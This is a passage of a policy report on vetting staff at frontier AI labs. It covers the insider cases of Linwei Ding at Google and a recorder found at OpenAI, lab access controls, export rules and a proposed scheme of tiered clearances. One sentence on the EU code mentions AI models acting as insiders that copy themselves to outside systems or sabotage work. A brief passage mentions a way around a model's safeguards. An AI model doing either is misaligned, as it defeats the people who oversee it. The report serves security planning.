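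An organisation can make reporting easier by making the first response mild. In the Human Reliability Program, somebody who reports a friend knows the immediate result will be a temporary removal, which is not in itself a reason to stop the friend's pay. People who expect a report to end a colleague's career are likely to wait until they are certain, which may be too late to prevent harm.

### Screening for commitment to safety

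Some employers also want recruits who care about safety enough to object when it is inconvenient. An AI lab might reasonably look for an engineer who would delay a profitable release over a failed test. But if it asks applicants whether they share its views on AI risk, most will know which answer to give. Those who admit they disagree will be turned away, though they may be the most likely to notice a mistake in the lab's plans.

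The nuclear programmes do not solve this problem. The Code of Federal Regulations defines reliability as the ability to follow safety and security rules, and its list of warning signs includes "failure to comply with work directives" and hostility towards authority. An employee who angrily refuses an unsafe order could show both signs. The right to a hearing before an outside judge gives that employee some protection, but a private company may offer nothing similar.

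A related argument about trust arose in 2019 within effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence to do the most good. *EA is vetting-constrained*, a post on the movement's online forum, proposed that its main shortage was the capacity to judge whom and what to fund, rather than money or talented people. According to the post, funders without the time to assess strangers tended to support people they already knew or who had established reputations. If that is right, a shortage of vetting can produce conformity even when nobody wants it, because a funder's acquaintances are likely to share the funder's views.

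One reply is that judging people well is itself a rare talent, so a shortage of vetting is partly a shortage of talent. Another is that organisations must also train and manage the good people they find. In the same year, Open Philanthropy, a large funder close to the movement, reported that it had found many strong applicants for research jobs but could train and manage only a few of them. Faster vetting would not have removed this limit, which is the one Penrose described. An outside assessor could help a funder judge strangers but could not supervise them once they had started work, so a shortage of vetting and a shortage of management need different remedies.

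An employer can reduce the pressure to conform by asking about conduct instead of belief. Interviewers can ask every candidate to describe a time when they reported their own mistake or delayed a project because of a risk, and then ask a referee what happened. They can also give candidates one of the organisation's real safety plans and score how well they criticise it, whatever they conclude. At least one interviewer should be someone who disagrees with the organisation's leaders about safety, because interviewers easily mistake agreement for good judgement.

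These methods are probably better than asking candidates about their beliefs, but they are unlikely to be very precise. Young candidates may never have had the chance to stop a project, and criticising a plan in an interview carries no risk when the interviewer has asked for criticism. An employer learns more from how people act when objecting could lose them a bonus or a promotion. It can observe this only after hiring them, and only if those who object keep their jobs.

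## Personnel security at AI labs as they have grown

Frontier AI labs publish far less about vetting than nuclear operators do. Anyone can look up which checks a nuclear power plant must run before giving a worker access, and how often it must repeat them. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind publish no such schedule, and no figures on how many applicants fail their checks or how many recruits start work before the results arrive. Outsiders have to rely on court records, job adverts, former employees and short company statements. An OpenAI spokesperson told the Wall Street Journal, in a report republished by Mint, that the company has a security team with experience in physical security and insider risk. The statement does not specify whom the team checks or how thoroughly.

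The size of the labs is uncertain. OpenAI and Anthropic, as private companies, have not had to publish how many people they employ, and Alphabet reports a total for its whole group rather than for Google DeepMind, so press estimates are hard to check. Without reliable headcounts over time, it is hard to work out what share of a lab's staff is new. If a lab grows from 4,000 people to 5,000 in a year while a tenth of the original staff leave, about 28% of its workforce will be new. If it grows from 2,000 to 5,000 with the same rate of departures, the figure is 64%. OpenAI and Anthropic both plan to sell shares to the public, and American rules require companies that do so to state how many people they employ. The figures should therefore improve, but they still won't include how many of those people can access the model weights.

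### What one person could damage

The posts that matter most give access to one of five things. The table lists the harm a malicious or careless employee could do with each and the controls that would limit it.

| Access to | Possible damage | Controls that would help |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights | Copying the model, so that a rival or a hostile state can run it without safeguards | Few people with access; two people for any copy; limits on how much data can leave |
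| Training code and research | Revealing how to build a similar model; hiding a flaw in the next one | Separate stores for separate projects; a second person to review each change |
| Security systems | Opening accounts for outsiders; switching off alarms; erasing evidence of a theft | Logs that administrators cannot alter; a second approver |
| Dangerous-capability tests | Leaking details that would help someone make a weapon; passing a model that should have failed | Repeat tests by people outside the team |
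| Safeguards | Weakening the filters that block dangerous requests; telling outsiders how to get round them | Testing by another team before release |

The first two kinds of access attract thieves. Andrew Grotto, a former White House cyber official, explained why in Axios' *Insider threats are AI developers next hurdle* (2024). Someone who steals a chip maker's secrets still needs the resources to build the hardware, whereas someone who steals AI code can use it quickly. The last two kinds can lead to harm without any theft. For example, Ben, the invented engineer who signs off tests he has not run, could let a dangerous model through.

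Some people whose access would be useful to a spy hold none of these posts. OpenAI tells its staff to wipe whiteboards after meetings in case somebody has recruited the cleaners. Executives are harder to vet, because founders never applied for their jobs and their subordinates are unlikely to vet them. Aernout Reijmer, a former security chief at the chip-equipment maker ASML, estimated that 90% of companies completely ignore the risk of a spy targeting an executive. His guess and a recruiter's remark that "security teams don't have a veto" both appear in *Help wanted*, a November 2026 Reuters report in The Straits Times.

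### Linwei Ding at Google

Linwei Ding, a Chinese national, joined Google as a software engineer in 2019 after working for several other Silicon Valley companies. He worked on the supercomputers that train AI models. According to NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?*, he uploaded confidential files to his personal Google Cloud account from 21 May 2022 to 2 May 2023. The files described Google's chips and the software that makes thousands of them work as one machine. Prosecutors first counted more than 500 files and later more than 1,000. In December 2023, less than two weeks before he left Google, he downloaded the material to his own computer.

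While still at Google, Ding discussed becoming chief technology officer of a Chinese start-up, Rongshu, and then founded another, Zhisuan. Prosecutors said he did not tell Google about either. According to Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup*, they also said that while he was promoting Zhisuan in China, an intern used Ding's identity card at Google to make it seem he was in the office.

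Prosecutors charged Ding, a former Google engineer, with stealing trade secrets in March 2024. They later added charges of economic espionage, which requires knowing or intending that the theft will benefit a foreign government. In January 2026 a jury convicted him on seven counts of each, according to the Justice Department's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage and Theft of Confidential*. In August Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the espionage convictions because the evidence of that knowledge or intent was too weak. He called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*. He left the trade-secret convictions in place and on 1 September sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison, this time calling the theft "systematic" and "brazen".

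Ding is appealing, and the State Department has since sanctioned his business network, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*. Some news reports in October and November still said that he stole for China, without mentioning that the judge had overturned the espionage convictions.

Nothing in the public record suggests that a check in 2019 would have stopped him. He made the first upload about three years after Google hired him, around the time he was discussing the job in China. This fits the pattern American researchers found among spies who turned after joining. Narrower access might have reduced what he could take, but he needed some of this information for his work. Blocking uploads to personal accounts would have been more direct.

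Google had its best chances to catch Ding while he was employed there. He uploaded files for almost a year, had two undisclosed outside ventures, and had someone else using his card in California while he was in China. A company that compares door records with travel and network logins could notice such card use without having to judge anyone's character. A yearly declaration of outside interests would have been less effective, since Ding could have lied, but a false declaration would have given Google grounds to act as soon as it learned of either venture.

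### The recording device at OpenAI

The second case has not reached trial. Abdulrahman Alfozan, a 35-year-old Saudi engineer, joined OpenAI's product team in July 2025. On 30 September 2026 the company's security staff found a thumb-sized recorder, wrapped in toilet paper, behind the television in a conference room where executives met one another and government officials. Recorders of that type sell for $24. According to the criminal complaint, described in the Los Angeles Times' *Here’s what we know about the man who allegedly bugged an OpenAI* (2026), staff then put a camera in the room, and it filmed Alfozan looking behind the television.

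Federal agents arrested Alfozan on 9 October, and OpenAI dismissed him the same day. A grand jury indicted him on 27 October for intercepting oral communications, an offence that carries up to five years in prison. He pleaded not guilty on 6 November. OpenAI said it had no indication that he had improperly accessed or taken model weights, source code or customer data.

Investigators at first recovered no recordings from the device's memory card. In a filing on 23 November, prosecutors said they had found hundreds of audio files on Alfozan's computer, dozens of them from OpenAI meetings that September, and a photograph on his phone of a confidential document about a partnership with another company. The Straits Times' *Detained ex-OpenAI engineer likely captured secrets on hidden bug, US says* (2026) reports that he appeared to have sorted the files by date and renamed them by content. Prosecutors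 said the recordings totalled more than 160 hours and included at least one meeting with a foreign government, according to Antena 3's *Un inginer saudit de la OpenAI a înregistrat în secret ședințele companiei*, a Romanian account of a Financial Times story.

It is unresolved whether Alfozan was working for anyone. Prosecutors say that he was in frequent contact with people affiliated with the Saudi government while he was recording, and that a Saudi military official bought tickets to Saudi Arabia for Alfozan's wife and infant son, as CBS News' *Ex-OpenAI engineer accused of planting bug in office was in contact with* (2026) reports. His lawyers deny any covert ties and have portrayed him as a tinkerer whose curiosity went too far. In mid-November prosecutors said they were "not aware of any" evidence of espionage, trade-secret theft or work as a foreign agent. A week later a prosecutor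 told the court that Alfozan had trade-secret material on his computer.

Judge Alex Tse released the engineer on a $1 million bond, saying "there is no spy story that we are talking about right now", according to The Times of Israel's *US judge orders release of Saudi engineer suspected of bugging OpenAI HQ*. Prosecutors asked for him to be returned to custody and would argue for this on 3 December, according to KQED's *Federal Prosecutors Want to Revoke Release of Alleged OpenAI Spy* (2026). His trial is due to begin on 20 January 2027, though the defence plans to seek a delay.

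If the allegations are true, a check at hiring might have raised a question about Alfozan but would probably not have kept him out. His public profile listed him as a partner at a venture capital firm in Riyadh. But he had also spent five years at Meta and had been a permanent resident of the United States since 2020. An American adjudicator would have asked about the Riyadh firm under "foreign influence". OpenAI could have responded to the same information by asking him to report contacts with Saudi officials and keeping him away from its business with Saudi Arabia.

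His nationality would have been a poor reason to refuse him. His lawyer, William Pernik, said in The National's *OpenAI employee and Saudi suspect ‘came to the US with a dream’* (2026) that where someone was born "is not evidence of anything" and that national origin is a protected status in American law. Screening by nationality would also flag far too many harmless people to be useful, because the leading labs employ large numbers of foreign nationals and China supplies much of the world's best AI talent.

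Limits on access should have mattered more. Only executives and their assistants could book the conference room, and prosecutors say Alfozan had no authority to be in it, but a booking rule cannot physically keep anyone out. He also allegedly used Codex, an OpenAI productivity tool, to ask repeatedly about the company's meetings with a Saudi ministry and with Humain, an AI company backed by the kingdom's sovereign wealth fund. As an engineer on the product team, he had no obvious need to know about them. Such a tool makes loose permissions more dangerous because employees can find documents without knowing where they are kept.

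Observation did eventually work, since a routine check of the room found the device and OpenAI says AI then helped it identify a suspect. By then the recordings covered about three weeks of meetings. An automatic alert on his questions might have come sooner, but many employees ask about meeting rooms, so it would have needed a narrower trigger, such as repeated questions about one government from someone who did not work with it. OpenAI's logs of its internal tool would not have shown everything, because the questions about how to build and hide a recorder came, according to the complaint, from a chatbot account associated with his wife.

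### How much OpenAI's staff could see

The staff who had warned OpenAI's leaders about security since before late 2022 worried mainly about how much each employee could see. Five people familiar with the company told Reuters that it kept most of its code in a single repository, so anyone who could open it could read details of many projects unrelated to their own work. The repository's size may once have protected it, but AI agents can now search that much material. NDTV, which carried the report in November 2026, adds that OpenAI had kept much of its research documentation on GitHub and Slack, and that three people said the company had not regularly reviewed the security of its internal tools.

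OpenAI replied that much of its most sensitive work is in separate repositories with strict controls, and that the shared one excludes the model weights and some of its code. It also said that it now reviews its internal tools regularly. The two accounts are compatible, because many engineers may have been able to read a great deal without being able to copy a model.

Two break-ins support part of the staff's complaint. In 2023 an outsider took details of GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, from Slack channels that OpenAI said were open to the whole company. In July 2026 researchers at the security firm Hacktron AI broke into several employees' ChatGPT accounts and from there reached some internal systems, including the shared repository. None of the intruders was an employee, so vetting staff would not have stopped them, but they found what they did because ordinary staff could reach it.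 Giving all staff wide access increases the harm that a stolen password can do, as well as the harm that an untrustworthy employee can do.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, then a researcher at OpenAI, had made a similar argument in a 2023 internal memo called "OpenAI is China's leading AI lab", which he showed to some board members after the first break-in. Will DePue, a researcher who resigned in April 2026, wrote that AI leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security" because competition is so intense. Former employees may have grievances, and most of Reuters' sources were anonymous, but OpenAI's actions suggest that it saw a problem. In August 2026 Thibault Sottiaux, a senior executive, reassigned a quarter of its production engineers to security work, according to one of those sources, and in November the company announced that it was planning another "internal security sprint".

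### What the labs have done

By July 2025 OpenAI had tightened its limits on how many employees could see certain projects and where they could discuss them, a practice it calls "information tenting". It had also fitted fingerprint readers and required approval before its computers could connect to the outside internet. The Financial Times reported these changes, and Wilkins summarised them in *Increasingly Paranoid OpenAI Has Installed Fingerprint Scanners and Airgapped Systems to Prevent*. Later accounts of the shared repository suggest that tenting covered some projects but left much other work open. Somebody was also able to hide a recorder in an executive conference room despite the fingerprint readers.

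The labs also train staff to recognise recruitment by spies. OpenAI's sessions describe a stranger who brings a child to a playground and asks a parent about work, and an agent who offers sex or romance to get close to a target. Staff learn not to wear the company's logo outside the office. Anthropic and Google have given similar warnings. Such recruitment has happened in Silicon Valley. In 2022 a jury convicted Ahmad Abouammo, a former Twitter employee, of spying for Saudi Arabia. Prosecutors said he had passed on private information about the kingdom's critics for hundreds of thousands of dollars. Such training may help Carla, the invented recruit whose parents a foreign service has threatened, to report the approach promptly, but it will not stop an employee who has already decided to steal.

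The third measure is to hire people who used to do this work for governments. OpenAI put Paul Nakasone, a former director of the National Security Agency, on its board in 2024. Anthropic's national security advisory council includes a former deputy director of the CIA. Directors and advisers do not screen applicants, so the labs' job adverts are a better sign of their capacity to do this work. OpenAI has been looking for a senior investigator with counter-intelligence skills. Revelio Labs, which tracks hiring, told Reuters that frontier labs began advertising such posts explicitly only in the last couple of years, mostly at salaries of $200,000 to $500,000.

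Christopher Falkenberg, a former Secret Service agent who now runs a security firm, said that demand for such people exceeds the number with relevant experience. Labs can outbid the government for them, but some hires may come from the agencies that are themselves short of vetting staff. New security officers also need time to learn how a lab works before they can tell an odd download from a normal one, which is consistent with Penrose's argument about managers.

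Labs also need to pay attention to departures, because AI engineers often move between rivals. Apple and OpenAI have been in litigation over claims that employees took confidential files to new jobs, and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued an engineer who left for OpenAI. Ding's last download shows why a lab should look closely at an employee's final weeks.

### Promises on paper

The most specific written commitment on vetting is in the European Union's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), a voluntary code that helps companies show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed it. The code's safety and security chapter requires a company to define which attackers it intends to withstand, including insiders. Its measures against insiders include background checks on employees and contractors who have, or might reasonably obtain, access to unreleased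 model weights or to the systems that control access to them. The chapter also treats AI models as possible insiders, since they might copy themselves to outside systems or sabotage work, and its measures include isolating them. A company may use other measures if they achieve the same objectives.

The code lets the company decide how deep a background check should go and what should disqualify someone. It requires checks only for people within reach of unreleased model weights. Ding took descriptions of hardware and software, and Alfozan allegedly recorded conversations. Unless their jobs also brought them within reach of unreleased weights, a company could have complied fully with this part of the code without checking either man.

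Anthropic's promises have had a similar gap. When it introduced stronger protections for its models in May 2025, it announced that access to the weights would require two people's approval and that it would limit how fast data could leave its systems. Both are sound defences against a lone thief, but the *Responsible Scaling Policy* then in force committed Anthropic only to controls against basic insider risk, meaning the risk from people without access to the systems that process the weights. The policy expressly excluded sophisticated insiders and those working for a state, so its commitment did not cover the employees for whom vetting matters most.

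The system cards that labs publish with new models mostly cover the model's behaviour and safeguards, and contain little about staff. To check whether a lab keeps its promises, an outsider would need to know how many people could reach the weights in a given month and how many of them had completed a background check before getting access. An auditor could confirm both numbers without learning anyone's name. The recorder found in September shows that OpenAI does search its conference rooms, which is better evidence of actual practice than most of the written commitments provide.

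### Whether growth is to blame

Since Ding's indictment, people in the field have linked insider risk to fast hiring. John Carlin, a former Justice Department official, told Axios in 2024 that some smaller AI companies he had advised "just haven't thought about it at all", and that investors' pressure to launch products quickly made this worse. This plausibly explains how a start-up might neglect vetting, but neither case confirms it.

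Ding joined a large company that had run counter-espionage programmes for years, and started stealing long after any hiring rush could have affected his checks. Alfozan joined OpenAI while the leading labs were expanding fast, so his case is the more plausible example of rapid growth weakening vetting. But the alleged recordings began about 14 months after he arrived, and there is no public evidence that OpenAI skipped or hurried his checks. Randy Watt, whose firm sells security assessments, told the Wall Street Journal that "catching one guy means there are half a dozen out there". He may be right, but two detected cases are too few to estimate how many others exist, let alone whether they are more common among people hired in a rush.

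Complaints about wide access at OpenAI also began before ChatGPT made the company famous, when its staff was far smaller. Growth has since made the practice more dangerous. A small research group whose members all know one another can share nearly everything and accept the risk. If it keeps the same permissions after hiring thousands of people, each recruit gets the access that the founders once gave to colleagues they knew well.

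## Proposals to clear the staff of AI labs

People who want tighter vetting at AI labs propose four things. The government could investigate key staff and decide whether to trust them, as it does with its own employees. It could help with the investigation but leave the decision to the lab. The lab could both investigate and decide, with deeper checks for staff who have more dangerous access. Or the government could bar foreign nationals from the most capable models, whatever their individual records.

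The proposals would have different effects on Carla, the hypothetical recruit whose parents a foreign intelligence service has threatened. An official deciding on a clearance would weigh her family ties and could search intelligence files for signs that the service was interested in her. A government that only advised might warn the lab, which could still hire her but keep her off certain projects. A lab working alone would know about her parents only if it asked and she told the truth. A ban on foreign nationals would exclude her if she had a foreign passport but not if she was an American citizen, though the threat would be the same.

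### Clearances and the five security levels

Much of the thinking about clearances comes from work on protecting model weights. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a report by the research organisation RAND, defines five security levels by the attackers each should stop. Level 1 should stop amateurs, and Level 2 should stop professional hackers looking for easy targets. Level 3 adds organised cybercrime groups and insiders. Level 4 should withstand routine operations by the most capable states, and Level 5 should withstand their highest-priority operations.

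RAND's researchers list five ways to attack a lab through people: bribing staff, extorting them, placing a spy among the job candidates, putting pressure on the organisation itself, and exploiting access the organisation has approved. Vetting at hiring mainly addresses the spy among the candidates. Bribery and extortion usually happen later, when only repeated checks or a colleague's report could reveal them. Clearing individual engineers would do little about pressure on the organisation.

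Sella Nevo, who co-wrote the report, proposes in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* a national effort to make Level 5 achievable within two or three years. He argues that the market will not achieve this, because a lab would suffer only part of the harm from a theft and would fall behind its rivals if it alone spent heavily on security. When he wrote, Google DeepMind planned only Level 2 protection, which is not meant to stop insiders, for models that could substantially help someone cause mass casualties.

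For staff with access to sensitive systems, Nevo wants CISA and DCSA, the clearance agency, to design screening that does not slow hiring too much. This may require exceptions to employment law, and he cites the nuclear industry as a precedent. He also wants key people in the industry to get clearances faster, so that the government can share classified information about threats with them. This purpose is narrower than deciding who may access the weights. A lab's security chief may need a clearance to learn that a foreign service has targeted the company, but an engineer who copies weights every week may never need to see a classified document.

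A stricter proposal would require a security clearance for the most dangerous posts. Nevo comes close to this in his plan for government-owned data centres, which would admit only vetted people who are needed to run them. American agencies ordinarily grant clearances only to citizens, so the requirement would exclude nearly all foreign nationals from these posts, even those who would pass the investigation.

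### Help from the government, with the lab deciding

President Trump endorsed government help with vetting in June 2026. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gives the Pentagon, the Energy Department and the intelligence agencies 120 days to form partnerships with "willing" companies to secure the most advanced AI. The partnerships may include "assisting with personnel vetting", sharing intelligence about threats and running joint exercises. Companies can decline, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI*.

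The memorandum does not define this assistance. It could mean a training course for a lab's investigators or a search of intelligence files for every applicant. Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* suggests the government could keep the sensitive information and send the lab only a recommendation about access. The lab could ignore the advice, but few managers would give someone access to model weights after a government warning. The recommendation might therefore work as a refusal in practice, without the explanation and appeal people ordinarily get when the government denies them a clearance.

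The 120 days ran out in early October. On 7 October, according to IANS's *US senator warns of China threat in military AI models*, Republican Senator Jim Banks was still urging the Pentagon to ask the labs what counter-intelligence measures they had, which assets they considered most sensitive and how they controlled employees' access. Officials would need those answers before they could offer much help.

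### Vetting by the lab

Exporters of sensitive technology have vetted their own staff for decades under technology control plans, which set out who may see controlled technology and on what conditions. The Commerce Department's guidance lists six elements: management commitment, physical security, information security, personnel screening, training and self-evaluation. *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* recommends that AI labs adapt these plans and vet people more deeply as their access becomes more dangerous. The SL5 Task Force, which has written a standard for Level 5, also proposes graduated vetting, with monitoring and access controls.

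A chip company can log who opened which file, but an AI lab employee can use an unreleased model to produce sensitive information that no file contains. The lab would therefore have to log employees' prompts and the model's outputs.

Some members of Congress want the government to set out good practice or find out what labs do. An amendment filed with the House Rules Committee (2026) in June called for guidance on which AI roles need extra security and how to vet the people in them, but no contractor would have to follow it. In September Banks and Senator Kirsten Gillibrand, a Democrat, introduced a bill that combines voluntary guidance with compulsory reporting (Vincent, 2026, *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*). It would cover companies that have at least $100 million of Pentagon AI contracts and either spent at least $1 billion on AI research in three years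 or used a model from a company that did. According to The Vanguard USA's *Senate bill S. 5601 targets Pentagon AI supplier security*, these companies would have to describe their personnel vetting when they bid and recertify it at least every 90 days.

The bill would make it harder for a lab to neglect vetting without anyone noticing, but it would not set a minimum standard. It may not pass in its present form. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats will take control of both chambers in January, and any bill that has not passed by then lapses. This bill's sponsors come from both parties, so they could reintroduce it.

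### Exclusion and the letter of 12 June 2026

Before the memorandum, administration officials had suggested barring foreign employees at American labs from frontier models. *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* cites reporting by The Information that industry objections kept the idea out of an executive order that June. The labs' clearest known request about vetting is to keep their foreign staff. They have been less specific about which of their people should have clearances.

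On 12 June Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary, ordered Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign national access to Mythos 5 or Fable 5, then its most advanced models, and threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to a Bloomberg account in News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). The order covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees, and came close to excluding them. Anthropic disabled both models for all customers because it could not separate foreign users from American ones at short notice, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026).

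Lutnick does not seem to have been reacting to anything an employee had done. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) said the company had received no details, but understood the concern to be a way of getting round Fable 5's safeguards. The company had seen a demonstration that found a few minor software flaws, which it said other public models could also find. NDTV's *US order on AI models leaves Anthropic workers confused* reported that, nearly a week later, many employees still did not know why the government had acted.

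On 26 June Lutnick dropped the Mythos 5 licence requirement for Anthropic's foreign employees and a list of approved organisations, but reserved the right to change the terms, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Fable 5 stayed restricted. On 30 June he withdrew the requirement for both models, according to Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). He let Anthropic's foreign staff regain access before the general public, which suggests he did not see them as the main danger.

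The order was legally unusual. Commerce often writes privately to American companies, telling them they need a licence to deal with particular customers, such as Chinese buyers of chip-making equipment. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* called it unprecedented to apply such a requirement to every foreign national in the world. Mayer Brown's lawyers wrote that Commerce had never before treated an AI model itself as controlled technology, as opposed to its weights or source code. The department had also advised in three earlier opinions that using software remotely was not an export. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order.

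Jeffrey Kessler, who runs export controls at the Commerce Department, told a House committee in July that other agencies had not reviewed the restrictions and that no such review was required, according to S&P Global (2026). Commerce could therefore impose similar restrictions on another lab with little warning. Semafor's *US limits use of Anthropic AI models Fable 5 and Mythos* says that applying the rule to every lab might make it illegal to develop frontier models, because so many foreigners work on them. Commerce can grant licences, so this is overstated, but a lab with 1,000 foreign researchers might need 1,000 licences.

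### Foreign researchers and export rules

*Vetting Foreign AI Talent* cites an estimate by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a Washington research group, that about 70% of leading AI researchers based in the United States in July 2023 were born or educated abroad. The figure includes naturalised citizens and Americans who studied overseas, so the share of foreign nationals must be lower. The article also cites a tracker of leading AI conferences in which 38% of the researchers had taken their first degree in China, up from 29% five years earlier. The labs do not publish figures for their own staff.

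Under American export rules, showing controlled technology to a foreign person inside the United States counts as an export to that person's country, known as a "deemed export". If an Indian engineer in San Francisco reads a controlled design, the company has exported it to India and may need a licence. Most employees at an AI lab never need to see such technology, but some answers from an unreleased model could count as controlled, particularly in tests of whether the model can help someone make a weapon.

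Each licence application covers one person, and officials examine that person's résumé to assess the risk that the technology will end up elsewhere. The employee must stay away from the controlled work while the application is pending. Some exceptions exempt nationals of partner countries from this process, but no comparable exception covers Chinese nationals. Under separate rules for military technology, the government's policy is to refuse licences for Chinese nationals. A lab may therefore have to exclude them from some weapons tests, though they could still work on the model in other ways.

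These rules do not count permanent residents as foreign persons, so they would not have restricted Abdulrahman Alfozan, the engineer accused of bugging OpenAI. Mint's *AI national security threat* reported that after his arrest Amy Kremer, who chairs the campaign group Humans First, warned about federal oversight of foreign nationals at AI companies. She had a point that someone can learn a company's plans and partners without stealing a model, but an American employee could do the same.

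The best argument for excluding foreign nationals is that a foreign government can threaten its citizens' families. But citizenship is a poor measure of that danger, because a naturalised American's parents may live in the same town as those of a colleague who never became a citizen. Suppose a lab employs 1,200 foreign nationals and 1,800 Americans, and 1 in 1,000 of the foreign nationals is a serious risk, three times the rate among the Americans. Excluding all the foreign nationals would remove about two-thirds of the risky people, but also about 1,000 harmless people for each risky one, roughly five times as many as the polygraph at its most sensitive setting. Some of those excluded might then go to work for China, which recruits AI researchers worldwide.

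A provision in the military export rules offers a better model. For certain transfers, it lets a company screen employees for "substantive contacts" with particular countries, such as regular travel there, business ties or continuing contact with government agents. Carla's case would depend on her parents' situation and how she responded to the threat, and her nationality would not decide it.

### California's law on background reports

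Most frontier labs have their headquarters in California, where the Investigative Consumer Reporting Agencies Act regulates outside reports on job applicants, which can cover their character, reputation and way of life. An employer who orders a report must disclose the nature and scope of the inquiry in writing, get the applicant's written permission, and let the applicant request a copy.

Tom Lyons of the 2430 Group, which works against economic espionage, told the Senate Judiciary Committee that the law can prevent companies from checking for foreign influence. He argued that a counter-intelligence assessment "is not something that should be shared with the employment candidate". If the assessment notes that an applicant met a particular diplomat in Vancouver, and the applicant is a spy, he or she learns from it that somebody was watching the diplomat. The foreign intelligence service could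 then send another applicant with no such meeting on record.

But a secret report may be wrong. The diplomat may have met someone with the same name. Mistaken identity was one reason the Transportation Security Administration had to take back some of the airport screeners it dismissed in 2003. An applicant who never sees the accusation cannot correct it, and other labs may reject the same person if they buy reports from the same firm. Showing applicants the report also makes it harder for an investigator to present prejudice about a surname as intelligence.

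*Vetting Foreign AI Talent* proposes that Congress exempt a defined set of sensitive AI jobs from the state's procedural requirements and keep the protections for everyone else. The exemption would be more acceptable if applicants could still see the personal details an investigator had used to identify them, and if someone independent of the hiring team could read the whole report. If the government helped with vetting, officials could keep the intelligence to themselves, which would avoid part of the conflict, but applicants would have just as little chance to correct a mistake.

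### The argument for government clearance

The case for requiring clearances in a lab's most sensitive posts rests on five premises:

1. Some posts let one person do severe harm.
2. Companies cannot see what a state can.
3. State vetting detects enough of the risk.
4. The state can handle the numbers in time.
5. The gain exceeds the cost in lost talent, delay and silenced dissent.

No known insider has yet caused a catastrophe with an AI model, so a sceptic can question the claim about severe harm. Banks's October letter to the Pentagon cited Linwei Ding's conviction for economic espionage against Google, but a judge had overturned that conviction in August. However, safeguards that protect the public from a dangerous model do not constrain someone who has stolen it. Anthropic and outside testers had spent thousands of hours testing Fable 5's safeguards, but a thief with the weights could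 try to remove them. This supports strict vetting for the few people who could copy the weights or switch off the safeguards, but not for all staff.

It is less clear whether companies are so much worse than states at detecting spies, since labs have been hiring former intelligence agency staff. The Straits Times reports that a former cybersecurity director of the National Security Agency advises Anthropic. Such people know how spies work, but they cannot search their old employer's files. In October The New York Times reported that American intelligence officials had concluded that a woman close to Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, was a Chinese intelligence asset. Nvidia's board opened an investigation after that report, according to Lau and colleagues. If the officials were right, they knew something the company could hardly have found by itself. But they could have told the company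 without clearing anyone, so the case is at least as good an argument for sharing intelligence as for clearances.

The record of state vetting is the weakest part of the argument for clearances. Most American spies decided to spy after they had joined, and several passed a security review while they were spying. A defender can answer that a clearance also brings continuous vetting and a duty to report foreign contacts, and that it only has to improve on what the lab could do alone. Suppose 60 people hold the most dangerous posts, 1 in 1,000 applicants for those posts is a serious risk, and the lab's own checks catch half of the risky applicants. The chance that at least one gets in is about 3%. If the government caught half of those the lab missed, the chance would fall to about 1.5%. That reduction would justify considerable effort if one person could cause a disaster, but nobody has measured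 what share the government would catch.

Delay depends mostly on how many people need clearing. DCSA had at least 121,000 cases open in June 2026, and high-risk cases across the government had recently taken an average of 148 days from start to finish. If five labs each sent 100 people, they would add about 0.4% to the open cases, while 20,000 people would add about 17%. The government could also move lab staff to the front of the queue, but soldiers and officials further back would then wait longer. A limited scheme therefore looks feasible, provided the labs do not keep adding posts to the list as a precaution.

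The drawbacks are harder to measure. A clearance requirement would close the most dangerous posts to most foreign researchers, some of whom may be the best people for them. It could also discourage staff from speaking out. People with clearances sign a lifelong agreement to protect classified information, and an engineer who wants to warn the public about an unsafe model may be unsure what the agreement forbids. A government in dispute with a lab could pressure it by delaying its employees' clearances. This worry is realistic because the Pentagon named Anthropic a supply-chain risk in February 2026, and some people suspected that the June export order singled out the company for the same reason.

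Defenders of compulsory clearances can point out that the nuclear programmes give employees a way to challenge decisions, and that the law could explicitly protect safety complaints. Those protections would have to come first, because an engineer who fears losing a clearance will not risk a complaint before a court has interpreted a new rule. Without them, government advice on a few dozen posts offers most of the benefit of clearances with fewer of the dangers. Compulsory clearances across a whole lab are not justified, given the numbers involved, the loss of foreign staff and the small share of posts that need clearance.

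### Three tiers in a lab of 3,000

A hypothetical lab with 3,000 staff could apply graduated vetting in three tiers. The table uses assumed times to show how the total workload is calculated.

| | Basic | Sensitive | Critical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | 2,400 | 540 | 60 |
| Access | Released models and ordinary company systems | Unreleased models, training code, dangerous-capability tests, executives' private meetings | Copying weights, disabling safeguards, running security systems |
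| Checks before access | Identity, right to work, references, government lists of restricted people and companies | Also foreign travel, contacts, business ties and conflicts of interest | Also a detailed questionnaire, finances, interviews with people who know the candidate, and government advice if available |
| Investigator's time | 30 minutes | 6 hours | 40 hours |
| Time until a decision | 2 days | 3 weeks | 3 months |
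| Checks while employed | When the person changes jobs | Yearly declaration of outside interests and contacts | Continuous vetting and a yearly interview |

If the lab hires 1,000 people in a year in the same proportions, it takes on 800 at the basic tier, 180 at the sensitive tier and 20 at the critical tier. Vetting them takes 2,280 hours, the work of about one and a half investigators who each spend 1,600 hours a year on cases. Giving all 1,000 the deepest check would take 25 investigators, who would spend most of their time on people who could do little damage.

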